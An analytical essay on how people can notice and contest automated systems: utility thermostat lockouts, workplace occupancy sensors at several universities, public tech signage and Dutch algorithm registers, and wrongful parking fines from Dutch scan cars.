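The customers had joined AC Rewards, a voluntary programme that let Xcel adjust their thermostats on hot days to reduce demand on the grid. In return, they received a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year. They could normally cancel an adjustment, but according to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*, Xcel warned on its website that they could not do so in rare emergencies. This was the first time in the programme's six years that Xcel had locked customers' thermostats, and it blamed hot weather and a power plant failure.

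So people had consented in a sense, but overrides had worked for six years and they expected to be able to use one. Talarico told Denver7 he had no idea a lock was possible. The message he got was better than what many people affected by such decisions receive, since it said that somebody had intervened and gave a reason, but it gave him no way to change anything.

Xcel argued that brief, minor discomfort helps everybody. A utility trying to prevent a blackout also can't fully rely on a reduction in demand that thousands of people may cancel. These are reasonable arguments for locking thermostats in a real emergency, though the case would be stronger with an exemption for people whose health depends on cooling.

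### What programmes promise now

In August 2026, Xcel Energy told customers on its enrolment page that they could "opt out of any event, any time". An emergency lock may still be possible, because the general promise of an opt-out in 2022 also had an exception. In 2024 Google, which makes the Nest, said the same programme changed the temperature by up to 4°F until the event ended or the occupant changed the setting, and that Xcel might call "critical" events at any hour.

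On a hot day in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) also publicly asked Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher themselves between 3 p.m. and 10 p.m.

Even where an override works, using it can have consequences. Under Google's 2024 agreement for British Columbia, people who override an event may lose their reward. In Xcel's version for businesses, according to the Center for Energy and Environment, customers can opt out of as many "voluntary" events as they need, but Xcel may remove them from the program if they do so too often.

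Operators can also try to persuade people not to override the system. In *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*, Skrebe and Stumpf (2017) showed 14 people a scenario in which the heating switched off at peak demand and three overrides in a month would cost them a £5 rebate. Across this and four other scenarios, participants expected the system to notify them of its decisions, but a suitable explanation could dissuade them from overriding it.

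In *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues (2018) designed explanations to discourage people from interfering with smart heating systems. In a test with 60 people, written explanations improved understanding but did not increase trust. An explanation meant to stop people intervening may leave out what they would need to object, and they have no easy way to tell.

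### People who share the home but not the account

In British Columbia, only the utility's account holder can sign up, so one person can accept outside control for everyone in the home. Talarico's experience in his partner's house shows that another occupant may know little about it.

Control over a thermostat can also be unequal when no utility is involved. One father in Yang and Newman's study programmed the Nest by hand because he did not want it to learn from his family's changes, which he considered wasteful. A couple used remote access to check the temperature after their housekeeper had visited, instead of calling her as they once would have. A tenant whose landlord holds the account could turn the heating up and find it turned down again the next morning, with no app to show why.

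In Minnesota, residents of apartments, condominiums and mobile homes are not eligible for the AC Rewards programme, according to Xcel Energy's *Program FAQs*, so they are not subject to its controls and do not receive its payments.

Field studies have also had trouble reaching such people. McAreavey and colleagues wanted 20 households from social housing for the Squid study, but had to use ten middle-class households instead, nine of them recruited through personal networks. Seven owned their homes. In the only shared flat, two of the five residents took part.

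## The Mites sensors in a Carnegie Mellon building

In a large workplace, the sensors belong to an employer or a research group, and most occupants have no say in the settings. At Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, a research group installed 314 sensing devices called Mites in TCS Hall, a new five-storey building. Some of the software researchers who worked there objected, and the dispute was still going on in 2023.

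Yuvraj Agarwal, a computer science professor, and Sudershan Boovaraghavan, then a doctoral student, led the project. Another professor, Chris Harrison, was also involved. *MIT Technology Review* investigated the dispute in April 2023, and Slashdot's *Inside the Bitter Campus Privacy Battle Over Smart Building Sensors* reproduces a long extract. Agarwal said the goal was a "safe, secure, and easy-to-use" network of connected devices.

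### How a device infers that a room is in use

Mites are general-purpose, unlike the motion sensor that switched the lights off on a quiet reader, so people can find new uses for them after installation. Each device is about the size of a light switch and has nine sensors, including a microphone, an infrared sensor and a thermometer. Together they collect 12 types of data. A description posted by a Slashdot user also mentions humidity, air pressure, light, vibration, magnetic fields, Wi-Fi signal strength and nearby Bluetooth devices. By combining such signals, one device can monitor a whole room without a separate sensor on every tap, door and projector.

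According to the same description, the device reduces its raw readings to summary figures, such as the minimum, maximum, average and sum, and sends those out instead. For example, five motion readings of 0, 0, 4, 1 and 0 would give a minimum of 0, a maximum of 4, an average of 1 and a sum of 5. The summary leaves out the order of the readings, so anyone who receives it can tell that something moved, but not exactly when.

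The device also applies a Fourier transform, which measures a signal's strength at each frequency, and combines the results. For sound, this could be enough for a trained model to distinguish running water from conversation. The description calls the summary "non-reconstructable", meaning nobody can turn it back into the original recording.

*Enabling System Support for General-Purpose Sensing in Smart Environments* (Boovaraghavan, 2024) describes the software that processes the sensor data. MLIoT trains and runs the models that turn the data into inferences, and TAO combines those inferences into a context that people can understand. For example, a running tap and a humming microwave might suggest that somebody is making lunch. The thesis also presents Kirigami, a filter that runs on the device and removes human speech while keeping other sounds.

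These are serious privacy measures, but they mainly protect what people say. They do much less to hide whether anyone is there, which is one of the most useful facts for running a building. Even removing the microphone would not solve this. *Bounding Privacy Leakage in Smart Buildings*, a 2020 paper that used simulated data from a Swedish test building with four apartments, uses temperature and humidity as its example of a privacy leak because both are easy to correlate with occupancy.

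### Small signs and a bitter argument

The department moved into TCS Hall in the summer of 2020. The Mites were in hallways, conference rooms and private offices, and the team put up signs explaining what the sensors were and what they would collect. Later the team added a QR code linking to a 20-page FAQ. Some visitors found the letter-size signs easy to miss and hard to understand, according to a passage of the investigation quoted on Slashdot.

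The occupants had some notice, but critics wanted to be asked first. "It's not okay to install these by default," said David Widder, a doctoral student in software engineering who became one of the project's most vocal opponents. He and others argued that the sensors could at least detect when a room was occupied and would subject them to experimental surveillance without their consent.

Agarwal explained the project to students and faculty at a town hall meeting in April 2021. The researchers thought they were building the privacy protections that commercial devices often lack, and they had taken steps to anonymise the data. Their critics did not think good protections made up for the missing consent. The argument became personal, with accusations of bullying, vandalism, misinformation and workplace retaliation.

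Some of Slashdot's readers thought the critics were overreacting to ordinary equipment. Building codes can require occupancy sensors, ventilation systems often measure carbon dioxide, and many offices already have cameras and keycards. Another reader replied that detecting someone in a large shared office usually doesn't identify them, but detecting someone in an employee's private office shows that the employee is at work.

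That reply seems right, and it also explains why anonymising the data did not settle the matter. If only one person uses a room, a device that records no names can still record that person's working hours. The "ordinary equipment" argument also leaves out that Mites are general-purpose. People can accept or reject a motion sensor wired to a lamp because its use is obvious, but occupants who agreed to a Mites device would be agreeing partly to uses that nobody has thought of yet.

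The project continued despite the objections. In 2023 Building Design + Construction's *Carnegie Mellon University's research on advanced building sensors provokes heated controversy* described the work as ongoing, and Boovaraghavan's thesis, posted in November 2024, presents the deployment as showing what such systems can do. Agarwal had hoped the process could be "a blueprint for smaller universities". Widder agreed that other institutions would pay attention to what Carnegie Mellon did, which was partly why he objected.

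### Ten people and one microphone

Consent is fairly simple in a private office with one regular occupant, because the device stays on or goes off depending on whether that person agrees. In a lab where ten people share one microphone, no setting can match everyone's choice if nine agree and one refuses.

If each person has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten people in a room agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 30 people it falls to about 4%. A rule that everyone must agree would therefore keep the sensors out of most large shared rooms, even if nearly everybody liked them. A majority vote would still leave objectors in a room with the microphone, and visitors and cleaners would probably not get a vote. The regular occupants are not equals either, since a doctoral student may be reluctant to veto a project that their supervisor supports.

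One way around this is to attach the choice to something each person carries. The University of California, San Diego tried a version of this in 2023 when it expanded a programme that estimates how crowded a place is from the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals of phones and laptops. Tan (2023) reported in *UC San Diego's expanded on-campus surveillance raises privacy and retaliation concerns* that the university planned to put sensors in more than 100 buildings. The only way to opt out was to turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Alexander Wenzel, a graduate student in bioinformatics, pointed out that he could not work without an internet connection.

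The university first officially told students about the expansion on 29 June, more than a week after the sensors had gone into research buildings, and promised to gather the community's views that autumn. It said the data were anonymised and would be used only to manage space. Maya Gosztyla, another graduate student, worried that the university could use them during a strike to see which labs were empty. Removing names would not prevent that, because lab occupancy alone could show where workers as a group were absent.

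Anonymity can also make it impossible to withdraw later. The University of Leeds has studied how people move around buildings by picking up signals from their devices. Its *Frequently asked questions* warns participants that the university cannot remove their data once they have left the area, because nobody can tell whose signals are whose. This is a reasonable consequence of not identifying people, but someone who learns about the study a day later cannot get their data deleted, and so cannot take the fifth step of a successful challenge, correcting the record.

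### Ten days at Northeastern University

Graduate students at Northeastern University in Boston did get their desk sensors removed, and it took them ten days. According to Silverman's *NU administration removes occupancy sensors in ISEC*, David Luzzi, the senior vice provost for research, emailed faculty in the Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering Complex (ISEC) on 16 September 2022 about a study of how much people used their assigned desks. He promised that the sensors would not record anyone's identity or rate anyone's performance, and that the university would not share the information with supervisors. The sensors were installed under the desks on the night of 26 September, and graduate students said nobody had told them.

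One of the labs belonged to the university's Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute. Xenia Dragon, a doctoral student, found documentation online, set up a radio and within hours was receiving everything the sensors sent, all of it unencrypted. Because the university had assigned each desk to a user, anyone with the same equipment and a seating plan could see who was at work. The provost, David Madigan, later repeated that the sensors could not identify specific individuals. This may have been true of the sensors on their own, but not when their data was combined with the seating plan.

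More than 250 students, faculty and staff signed an open letter, most in under 24 hours. Engin Kirda, a computer science professor, asked Luzzi to pause the study and consider other sources of data, such as door-lock logs. Students on the sixth floor took the sensors off their desks and piled them on a kitchen table. Protesters also arranged some of the sensors to spell "NO!".

The students also questioned the study's methods. According to von Hippel (2022), in *It's Not Science, Just Surveillance (and it's Under Your Desk)*, they argued in their letter that people who did not want to be monitored would avoid their desks, which would spoil the data. They also complained that the university had not gone through its institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research on people. Von Hippel writes that Luzzi replied that the devices detected any source of heat, not humans in particular,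 and said, "we are not doing any science here." But his own email had announced a study. His point about heat is also weak, because a heat sensor under an assigned desk is there to detect the person who sits at it.

Luzzi held a town hall meeting on 6 October and sent an email at 3 p.m. that day announcing that the university would remove all the sensors from the building. Two days later Madigan confirmed that it had removed them and would not reinstall them.

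A settings page would at best have let each student switch off one sensor. The administration would still have had data on everyone else, and students would have had nowhere to ask whether the study was needed. By acting together, the students could combine Dragon's evidence about the radio signals with Kirda's suggestion of using door logs, and no individual had to stand out as having something to hide. Taking the sensors off the desks also let them override the system immediately.

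It is harder to say why the same kind of objection worked at Northeastern and not at Carnegie Mellon. The Northeastern students had a shared practical interest, since many feared that low desk use would become a reason to make them share desks. They were also opposing an administrator, whereas the Carnegie Mellon sensors were their colleagues' research and part of the basis for a doctoral student's thesis. Removing those sensors would have seriously set back the work of people in the same building. Northeastern's sensors were also easy to pull off a desk, and it was even easier to show that they were insecure.

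Few workplaces have a cybersecurity lab like the one on ISEC's sixth floor. The building's cleaners could not have intercepted the radio signals, and workers without 250 colleagues willing to sign a letter might reasonably keep quiet. Even the students won a promise that covered only those sensors. Ankit Mittal, a doctoral student whose experiments had suffered from radio interference, still worried that the university might try again without telling anyone.

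A permanent committee could give people a place to object before anyone installs sensors. *Open Data, Grey Data, and Stewardship*, a 2018 article, describes a privacy board of faculty and administrators at the University of California. The board has considered policies on cameras and drones and requests to monitor campus networks, and other campuses of the university set up similar boards. But such boards are advisory, so an administrator who has already bought the sensors could ignore their advice.

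### What occupants want to know and control

The students who protested are not typical office workers, but surveys suggest that their basic demand is common. *Exploring Smart Commercial Building Occupants' Perceptions and Notification Preferences* (2023), a US survey, found that about 93% of participants who considered a scenario with cameras wanted to be notified about the devices. They were more interested in who could see the data and for what purpose. In another scenario, about 96% thought their company would have access, while 68% were comfortable with having access themselves rather than the company.

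The participants therefore understood who would receive the data. One wanted to know about location tracking because knowing "prevents people from being blindsided" by information they thought nobody had. But they were responding to hypothetical scenarios, and saying yes to a notice takes no effort. The survey can't show how many of the 93% would read a sign in a hallway, let alone 20 pages of questions and answers.

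A notice that lists only the sensors may also draw people's attention to the wrong thing. *Occupant Privacy Perception, Awareness, and Preferences in Smart Office Environments* (2022), an interview study in a smart office building, points out that machine learning can infer personal information even from sensors that people regard as non-intrusive. Consent is often only implicit, and occupants may not know what the operator collects. A sign reading "temperature sensor" would be accurate but would leave out the inference that matters, that somebody is in the room.

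Many people trust tape stuck over a webcam more than the webcam's indicator light. Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* that anyone can see how the tape works and check that it is still there. Many smart speaker owners likewise distrust the mute button and unplug the device. Do and colleagues want controls that people can move by hand, that make the sensor's state easy to perceive, and that turn sensing off when the user no longer needs it. They report that three prototypes built on some of these ideas increased trust.

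In a shared office, a visible shutter or power switch would have one advantage over an app, because everyone in the room could see whether the sensor was on. People would still have to decide who was allowed to touch it. Do and colleagues explicitly limit their proposal to devices that people own and operate themselves, which excludes a sensor that an employer has put on the wall.

Better occupancy sensors are still worth developing. *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026) describes a planned study at the University of Illinois that will place a small microphone device next to an ordinary motion sensor in labs and lecture rooms. Some participants will sit and read for 30 minutes, to test whether the new device still counts a room as occupied when a motion sensor would treat it as empty. The researchers will store only data already processed on the device, except in short sessions with people who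 have agreed to be recorded, and they will not start until the university's review board approves. They also plan to train one model to infer people's sex from the processed data and another to identify the speaker. This is a sensible precaution, because the processed data may not be anonymous even after the recording is deleted.

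## Street signs and public registers of algorithms

A university can email the people whose rooms it fits with sensors, but a city has no list of the people who walk past a camera on a lamp post. It can instead put up a sign near the camera or publish a register that anyone can check later.

### Hexagons on a pole

Some signs use Digital Trust for Places and Routines (DTPR), an open standard of icons and terms for technology in public places. Google's Sidewalk Labs started it in 2019 while planning a high-tech neighbourhood in Toronto (Wray, 2023, *Can signage build trust in how cities use technology and data?*). Critics accused the company of "surveillance capitalism", and it abandoned the neighbourhood in 2020, citing economic uncertainty. Helpful Places, a Toronto enterprise led by Jacqueline Lu, who used to work at Sidewalk Labs, now maintains the icons.

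A standard sign is a cluster of hexagons, which Helpful Places' *Signage* explains in detail. A black one gives the purpose of the technology, and a white one carries the logo of the organisation responsible. Another has a QR code and a short web address, which lead to a page with more detail and a way to comment. A further hexagon names the technology, and its colour has a meaning:

- Yellow: the system collects information that can identify a person.
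- Blue: it collects such information but keeps nothing that could identify anyone.
- White: it collects no identifying information.

Boston first tried the signs in 2020. Washington, DC, the Canadian town of Innisfil and the Angers region in France joined it in a trial in 2022. Signs have also gone up in Charlotte, Detroit, Porto, Sydney Olympic Park and a railway station in Bristol. Calgary has started a trial too, described in its *Digital Trust for Places & Routines (DTPR) Pilot*. Still, Helpful Places' *Who We Are* counts only "more than ten local organisations" since 2020.

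The signs' colours show whether a system can identify people, but not what it might do to them. At Sydney Olympic Park, a system that analysed crowd sentiment got a blue hexagon. Helpful Places chose blue partly for its "calming properties". The blue hexagon followed the rules because the system kept no personal information, but a visitor might care more that a camera was judging the crowd's mood.

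Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who sat on an advisory panel for the Toronto project, told Wray that the most sensitive uses, such as face recognition, should have a red symbol. He also wanted the sign to give the legal authority for collecting the data, the operator's name and ideally a phone number. "I mean, how often do you use QR codes?" he asked. He had once offered 100 Canadian dollars to anyone who could show him a business's surveillance camera that met minimum privacy guidelines, including an adequate sign, but nobody had claimed the money.

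### What passers-by did in Washington

The most useful numbers come from Washington, where the transport department was testing cameras that counted traffic and detected speeding and near-misses. *Deploying Digital Trust for Places and Routines (DTPR) in DC* (Farra and Lu, 2023) reports what 672 people did as they passed signs in three places.

| Place | People observed | Passed without noticing | Noticed but did not stop | Stopped to look | Opened the web page |
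|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida and Georgia Avenues | 196 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Street event, 12th Street | 120 | 63% | 18% | 13% | 6% |
| 1st and L Streets | 356 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 0% |

At the two ordinary street corners, almost nine in ten people missed the sign, and about ten of the 552 stopped. The seven or so people who opened the web page were all at the street event, where city staff had a booth and children played hopscotch on DTPR hexagons.

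Farra and Lu caution that there were too few sessions to draw firm conclusions. The sessions also took place before the city installed the trial's signs at the camera sites, and an observer can't always tell whether somebody noticed a sign. Farra and Lu both worked for Helpful Places, which if anything makes such poor figures more believable.

The evidence that people understood the signs is weaker. Staff surveyed 32 people, usually by asking them to look at the sign and explain what it meant. They generally understood that the city was trying something new to make streets safer, and 75% supported the technology after seeing the sign and the web page. But people could understand the city's aim without knowing that cameras on two of the streets read number plates. Those surveyed had also stopped to talk to staff, which most pedestrians would not do.

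In the eleven weeks after the first of the trial's 16 signs went up, the web pages had more than 700 visitors. About a fifth clicked for more detail, just over a tenth gave feedback, and nobody sent an email. Nobody counted the pedestrians, so the share who visited the pages is unknown. Across all four places in the 2022 trial, almost 1,400 people used the codes on 48 signs, or about 29 per sign.

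Boston's experience suggests that the content of signs matters too. The city's first signs were stickers, which did not hold up well in winter. According to the City of Boston's *Digital Trust for Places and Routines*, residents liked the conversational language on later versions but wanted better access to the data and to know how it related to their own lives and neighbourhoods.

More signs may not help. One of Washington's signs got less attention in a place already crowded with political and other notices. Clement worries that signs everywhere would make surveillance seem normal and distract people from the cameras that matter most, so he would start where people's rights are at stake. Lu replies that the technology is already widespread and that signs start a conversation that isn't happening today. Clement's priority seems sensible, especially because people who get used to signs may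 assume that a street without one has no cameras.

A printed sign also can't show whether a camera is on. *Amsterdam introduces mandatory register for sensors* (Wray, 2021) describes three cameras with visible shutters that the city's Responsible Sensing Lab tried. The first camera's shutter followed a timetable, and residents could temporarily switch off the second camera. Somebody had to wind the third by hand every week, which was meant to make the city consider whether it still needed the camera.

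### Who has to register what

Unlike a street sign, a register has room for a full explanation, but people have to know it exists and look for it. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers of algorithms in 2019 or 2020 (accounts differ). These registers gave details of each system's data and whether a human oversaw it. Amsterdam merged its register into the Dutch national one in January 2025. By April 2026 the national register held over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 public bodies, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026).

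An entry has fields for the system's purpose, its advantages and drawbacks, human involvement, risks, legal basis, impact assessments, data and technical design. It also gives a contact address and the date of the last change.

No general law obliges Dutch public bodies to register their algorithms. The Algorithm Register's own website had said that a legal duty would come, but in September 2025 the state secretary for the interior told parliament in a letter that such a duty was "(not yet)" opportune. The letter relies instead on political commitments (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. The infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van IenW) set itself a deadline of 2026 for registering all its "impactful" algorithms.

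Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening meldingsplicht sensoren* (2021) requires anyone who places a sensor on a street, vehicle or vessel, or in a building open to the public, to report it at least five days in advance and declare what data it collects. The rule exempts private individuals, so their video doorbells need not be reported, and it exempts sensors for public order and criminal investigation. The city publishes a map showing each sensor's type, its owner and whether it processes personal data. If an owner ignores warnings, the city can remove the sensor at the owner's expense.

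The register's stated aim is to let people contact the owner or complain to the data protection authority. In its legal study *Gemeentelijke grip op private sensorgegevens*, IViR expects only a limited improvement in the protection of rights, because the register's value also depends on enforcement and upkeep. The map also leaves out police cameras. A city spokesperson told Wray that revealing their locations could interfere strongly with their purpose, but this argument is weaker for cameras visible on poles than for hidden ones.

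### Reading the register with a fine in hand

A driver who stops in Amsterdam to unload a fridge may later receive a parking fine because a scan car, which uses cameras to read number plates, found no payment. The driver can look up the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Tax enforcement*, which Amsterdam last changed in July 2026.

Someone who has been fined already knows that there was a decision, which is the first step. The register entry is good for the second step, finding out who is responsible. Staff at a parking company called P1 review the images on the city's behalf, and the municipal tax authority issues the fine. The entry also includes an email address for the city's algorithm team.

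The third step is to get the reasons and the evidence. The driver learns from the entry that an inspector should have checked the surrounding photos for exceptions, including unloading, and that somebody should have assessed the situation on the spot if there was doubt. This is probably the most useful part of the entry, because it gives the driver grounds for an objection. The photos are on a separate website. The entry describes the system rather than this driver's case, so it doesn't show why the inspector rejected or overlooked the possibility of unloading.

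For the fourth step, the driver can object on the same website within six weeks. The city does not explain in the entry who decides the objection, how long that takes or how often drivers win. The entry does not cover the fifth step, having the record and the system corrected. The city also does not give the number of fines, misread plates or successful objections, so no one can tell from the entry whether this was a rare mistake.

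Amsterdam rates the system as low risk, names a misread number plate as the main danger, and leaves the register's field for advantages and drawbacks empty. The driver with the fridge has a different problem, because the camera read the plate correctly.

Other towns fill in the same fields differently. Veenendaal acknowledges in Algorithm Register's *Parking control* that its camera cannot read disabled parking cards and so wrongly flags cars that display them, which is why an enforcer always checks. This is a seam in Ehsan and colleagues' sense, and a disabled driver could cite it in an objection. Gouda lists only benefits in Algorithm Register's *Parking enforcement*. It also states that "There is no automated decision-making involved" because an employee checks each case before a fine, although the software selects the cases.

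A fined driver could probably also find the deadline and the website in the letter. The register describes the process and includes some facts that a letter might leave out, for example that Amsterdam's scan cars also collect data on parking demand. A resident who hasn't been fined might still want to contest that use.

Nobody appears to have published a count of people who have used a register entry to contest a decision. Visits to a register would be poor evidence of this, since they would include civil servants looking for a template as well as drivers who had been fined.

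### Readers acting for everyone else

*Dutch Comfort* (2021), an early criticism of Amsterdam's register, argued that the register revealed only the systems the municipality itself ran, while the police and the courts used others. If the register left out the contentious systems, it could widen the gap between what the government knows and what citizens know.

The national figures support the concern about omissions. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. Many were still experimental, and coverage has probably improved since then.

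Entries that do exist may be of little use. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that central government's own auditors examined 37 entries from ten national bodies. Two thirds had an empty field for impact assessments, and outsiders could not understand a third of the entries. The field for advantages and drawbacks listed almost only advantages. Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, which is worrying for cities because they often buy software.

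Defenders of registers can reply that ordinary citizens don't need to read them, as long as journalists, auditors and councillors do. The two audits partly support this, because a public register gave the auditors something to compare with reality. But the auditors found faults in the register itself, rather than using an entry to uncover a wrongful decision.

Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, interviewed 27 people who either produced the Dutch algorithm registers or monitored public bodies, and analysed 33 policy documents. The watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful, and public bodies disclosed information selectively. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), ombudsmen and civil society groups who looked at the entry for one municipal system, Avola, found that it raised more questions than it answered.

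Many of these readers also lack the time or expertise to follow up. According to *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority, councillors doubt their own knowledge of AI, and the few local audit bodies that study it do so only sporadically.

Nieuwenhuizen does see a possible benefit inside government, since having to publish an entry may discipline the organisation that writes it. The street signs had a similar effect. Staff in Washington said that filling in the DTPR categories helped them question suppliers about their technology, and Innisfil began revising its purchasing rules to demand the information up front. This could prevent some bad decisions, but it doesn't help people who are already disputing one.

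### Phones that announce sensors

A phone could in principle combine the two approaches by looking up a register and alerting its owner at the right place. The people behind DTPR hoped to connect their signs to personal software agents that would show what technology is nearby, according to FWD50's *FWDThinking Episode 16*. Carnegie Mellon researchers built a similar app, IoT Assistant, which looks up nearby devices in an online registry.

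There is little evidence that such apps are widely used, and hardly any on whether they help people contest anything. One likely obstacle is that they can announce only registered sensors. Even in Amsterdam, with its legal duty, an app that used the city's map would give no alert near a police camera or a neighbour's doorbell, and the user might conclude that there was no camera. Most cities have no such map.

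People would also have to install the app before they knew they needed it, and they would soon turn it off if it buzzed for every traffic counter. Alerts only for cameras capable of identifying people would be easier to tolerate, but they would depend on owners describing their cameras honestly. The app would also need the user's location, so unless the phone downloaded the whole map in advance, looking up nearby sensors would mean sending that location to yet another operator.

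## Dutch scan cars and wrongful parking fines

Drivers who get a parking fine by mistake at least know about it. Dutch municipalities use scan cars to help issue millions of fines a year. Drivers can object, so municipalities have records of how often they had to withdraw a fine.

The fullest study of those records is *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The authority sent questions to ten municipalities in late 2024, and the nine that used scan cars answered. It also spoke to suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group, and read news reports, council papers and tender documents.

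### From number plate to fine

The process usually runs like this:

1. The municipality chooses a route, sometimes with planning software that sends the car more often to streets where fewer people pay.
2. The driver of the scan car switches the cameras on and off with paddles on the steering wheel, because they would otherwise record oncoming traffic.
3. Software turns each plate into text and blurs any people in the photographs. The place and time go with the record.
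4. The car looks the plate up in the National Parking Register, a database of permits and payments. If the plate has a right to park, the system deletes the data. If not, it sends the plate and photographs to the municipality or its contractor.
5. A member of staff looks at the case and clicks to issue a fine or drop it.
6. The fine arrives by post or in the government's digital mailbox.

Legally, the fine is a late tax bill. The driver owes the unpaid parking tax plus a charge for enforcement costs, which national rules capped at €78.80 at the time of the study.

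The lookup in step 4 checks only whether the plate has a registered right to park in that place at that moment, and several kinds of innocent driver fail this check.

| What happened | What the lookup finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is unloading a fridge | No payment | Loading can be exempt |
| A disability card is behind the windscreen | No right to park | The card belongs to a person, not a plate |
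| The driver mistyped the plate in the parking app | No payment | The payment is under another plate |
| The driver is still opening the app | No payment | The payment comes a minute later |
| The payment system is down | No payment | The payment has not reached the register |
| A dent makes an H look like an R | No payment for somebody else's plate | The plate that is really there |

Some contractors repeat the lookup at night, when the computer systems should be up to date again. This helps when the register was out of date, but not in the cases of the fridge and the disability card. It may not help the driver who was still paying either, because the payment starts after the scan.

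The H and the R come from a real case. Ombudsman Den Haag (2024) describes someone in The Hague who received three wrongful fines, in December 2019 and January and February 2020, because the scan misread the last letter of a number plate.

### Why cities want them

One supplier told the authority that a scan car can check 1,200 parked cars an hour. That is far more than an officer on foot can check, so a city can cover more streets with fewer staff. Drivers who expect a check are more likely to pay, and some will leave the car at home, which is much of the reason for charging in a crowded centre. Dutch law forbids municipalities to profit from the fines, but they can presumably still collect more in ordinary parking payments when more people pay.

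Scan cars may also make enforcement fairer because they look up every plate in the same way, without favouritism, but people still decide where the cars go. Several municipalities send them more often to busy shopping streets and other places with many past fines, and the authority warns that this could lead to indirect discrimination against some neighbourhoods. Suppliers answer that their planning software also sets a minimum number of checks for every district.

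Equal checks don't guarantee that everyone pays, either. In The Hague, nearly 7,700 of 24,500 fines went unpaid because the city had no registration details for foreign drivers, according to research discussed in *Vragen van het lid Van der Plas (BBB)*, an exchange between a member of parliament and a minister (Van der Plas and Van Oosten, 2025).

### What a photograph leaves out

In all nine municipalities, a person reviews each case before it becomes a fine. Four or five (the study's counts are inconsistent) leave this entirely to staff in a closed office, who see the photographs and the plate, and often the car's colour and model or its history of fines. Most of the others send an officer to the car only if the photographs leave doubt, and at most two always send one.

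Employers set no time limit for the office staff, but the authority cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that these staff judge dozens of images a minute. Even at twenty a minute, they would spend an average of three seconds on each image.

Three seconds may be enough to see that a red Volkswagen is not the grey Renault registered under the plate the system read, so this kind of review can catch misread plates. It is much worse at recognising that a driver is unloading something, such as a fridge. A parked car with nobody beside it looks the same whether the driver is carrying something up the stairs or has gone shopping for the afternoon. More time would not help much, because the picture doesn't show what the driver is doing. An officer in the street can walk around the car, look through the windscreen and wait a few minutes.

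The authority adds that staff who work with a usually accurate system may stop looking for its mistakes, or fail to notice how little information it provides. When an MP asked whether so many errors made a human check necessary before a fine is issued, interior minister Heerma (2026) replied in *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder* that the municipalities in the study already had one, and that it did not guarantee correct fines. He was right that the check is no guarantee, but that is an odd reason to change nothing.

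Technical evidence about the cameras would not settle most disputes. When asked for its latest calibration reports, the municipality of Groningen said it had none, because the scanning system only registers plates and does not measure anything. It referred instead to a visual check of the scanned plates. That check addresses misread plates, but a driver who was unloading needs evidence of what was happening around the car.

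### How many fines are wrong

The municipalities in the study issued about 1.2 million fines in 2024. The authority scaled its figures up by population to the forty largest municipalities, assuming that nearly all of them use scan cars.

| Per year, national estimate | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans | 250 to 375 million |
| Fines | 3 to 5 million |
| Objections | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| Objections upheld | 300,000 to 450,000 |

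About one fine in ten therefore ends in a successful objection. Some wrongly fined people never object, so the authority puts the real share of wrongful fines above 10%. News reports such as DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) put the total number of wrongful fines at 500,000, which is a reasonable round estimate rather than a count.

The estimate could be too high. Two of the nine municipalities are among the country's four largest cities, and they issued 55 and 80 fines per 100 residents in a year. Five smaller cities issued between 5 and about 40. If the sample leans towards places that fine heavily, the national totals are too high. Some municipalities also counted fines they had cancelled for other reasons as successful objections.

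The estimate could just as easily be too low, depending on how many uncontested fines were wrong. If there were 4 million fines, 600,000 objections and 360,000 successful objections, all within the authority's ranges, then 3.4 million fines went uncontested. If 5% of those were wrong, that would add 170,000 wrongful fines, for a total of 530,000, or 13% of all fines. If 10% were wrong, the total would be 700,000, or 17.5%. A municipality can find out how many were wrong only by checking a random sample of uncontested fines, as the authority recommends.

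Many municipalities look at a more flattering number, the accuracy with which the cameras read plates. The authority shows what is wrong with this by following 1,000 scans. They lead to 11 fines and 2 objections, one of which succeeds. Suppose one more driver was wrongly fined but did not object. Then only 0.2% of the scans ended in a wrongful fine, which sounds superb. But 2 of the 11 fines were wrong, or about 18% (the authority itself gives 15%). This second measure is the false discovery rate:

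false discovery rate = wrongful fines / all fines

It is the right measure for anyone who has just opened the envelope, because it gives the chance that a fine is wrong.

None of this shows that scan cars get a larger share of fines wrong than officers on foot did. The authority writes early in the study that its data are too incomplete for that comparison, then concludes that the share has risen sharply. Its evidence supports only the first statement. The number of wrongful fines has very probably risen, because scan cars check far more vehicles.

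### Two readings of "40 to 62 percent"

News outlets also reported a range of 40 to 62%, but disagreed about what it measured. DutchNews wrote that only this share of motorists "stay the course and get the fine annulled", which seems to mean a share of everyone wrongly fined. According to IamExpat's *Scan cars issue around 500.000 incorrect parking fines*, it is the share of contested fines that are cancelled.

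The range does not appear in the study, but the study's figures fit IamExpat's version. Both 300,000 successful objections out of 500,000 and 450,000 out of 750,000 give a success rate of 60%. DutchNews's version would require knowing how many wrongly fined people never object, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no direct information about them.

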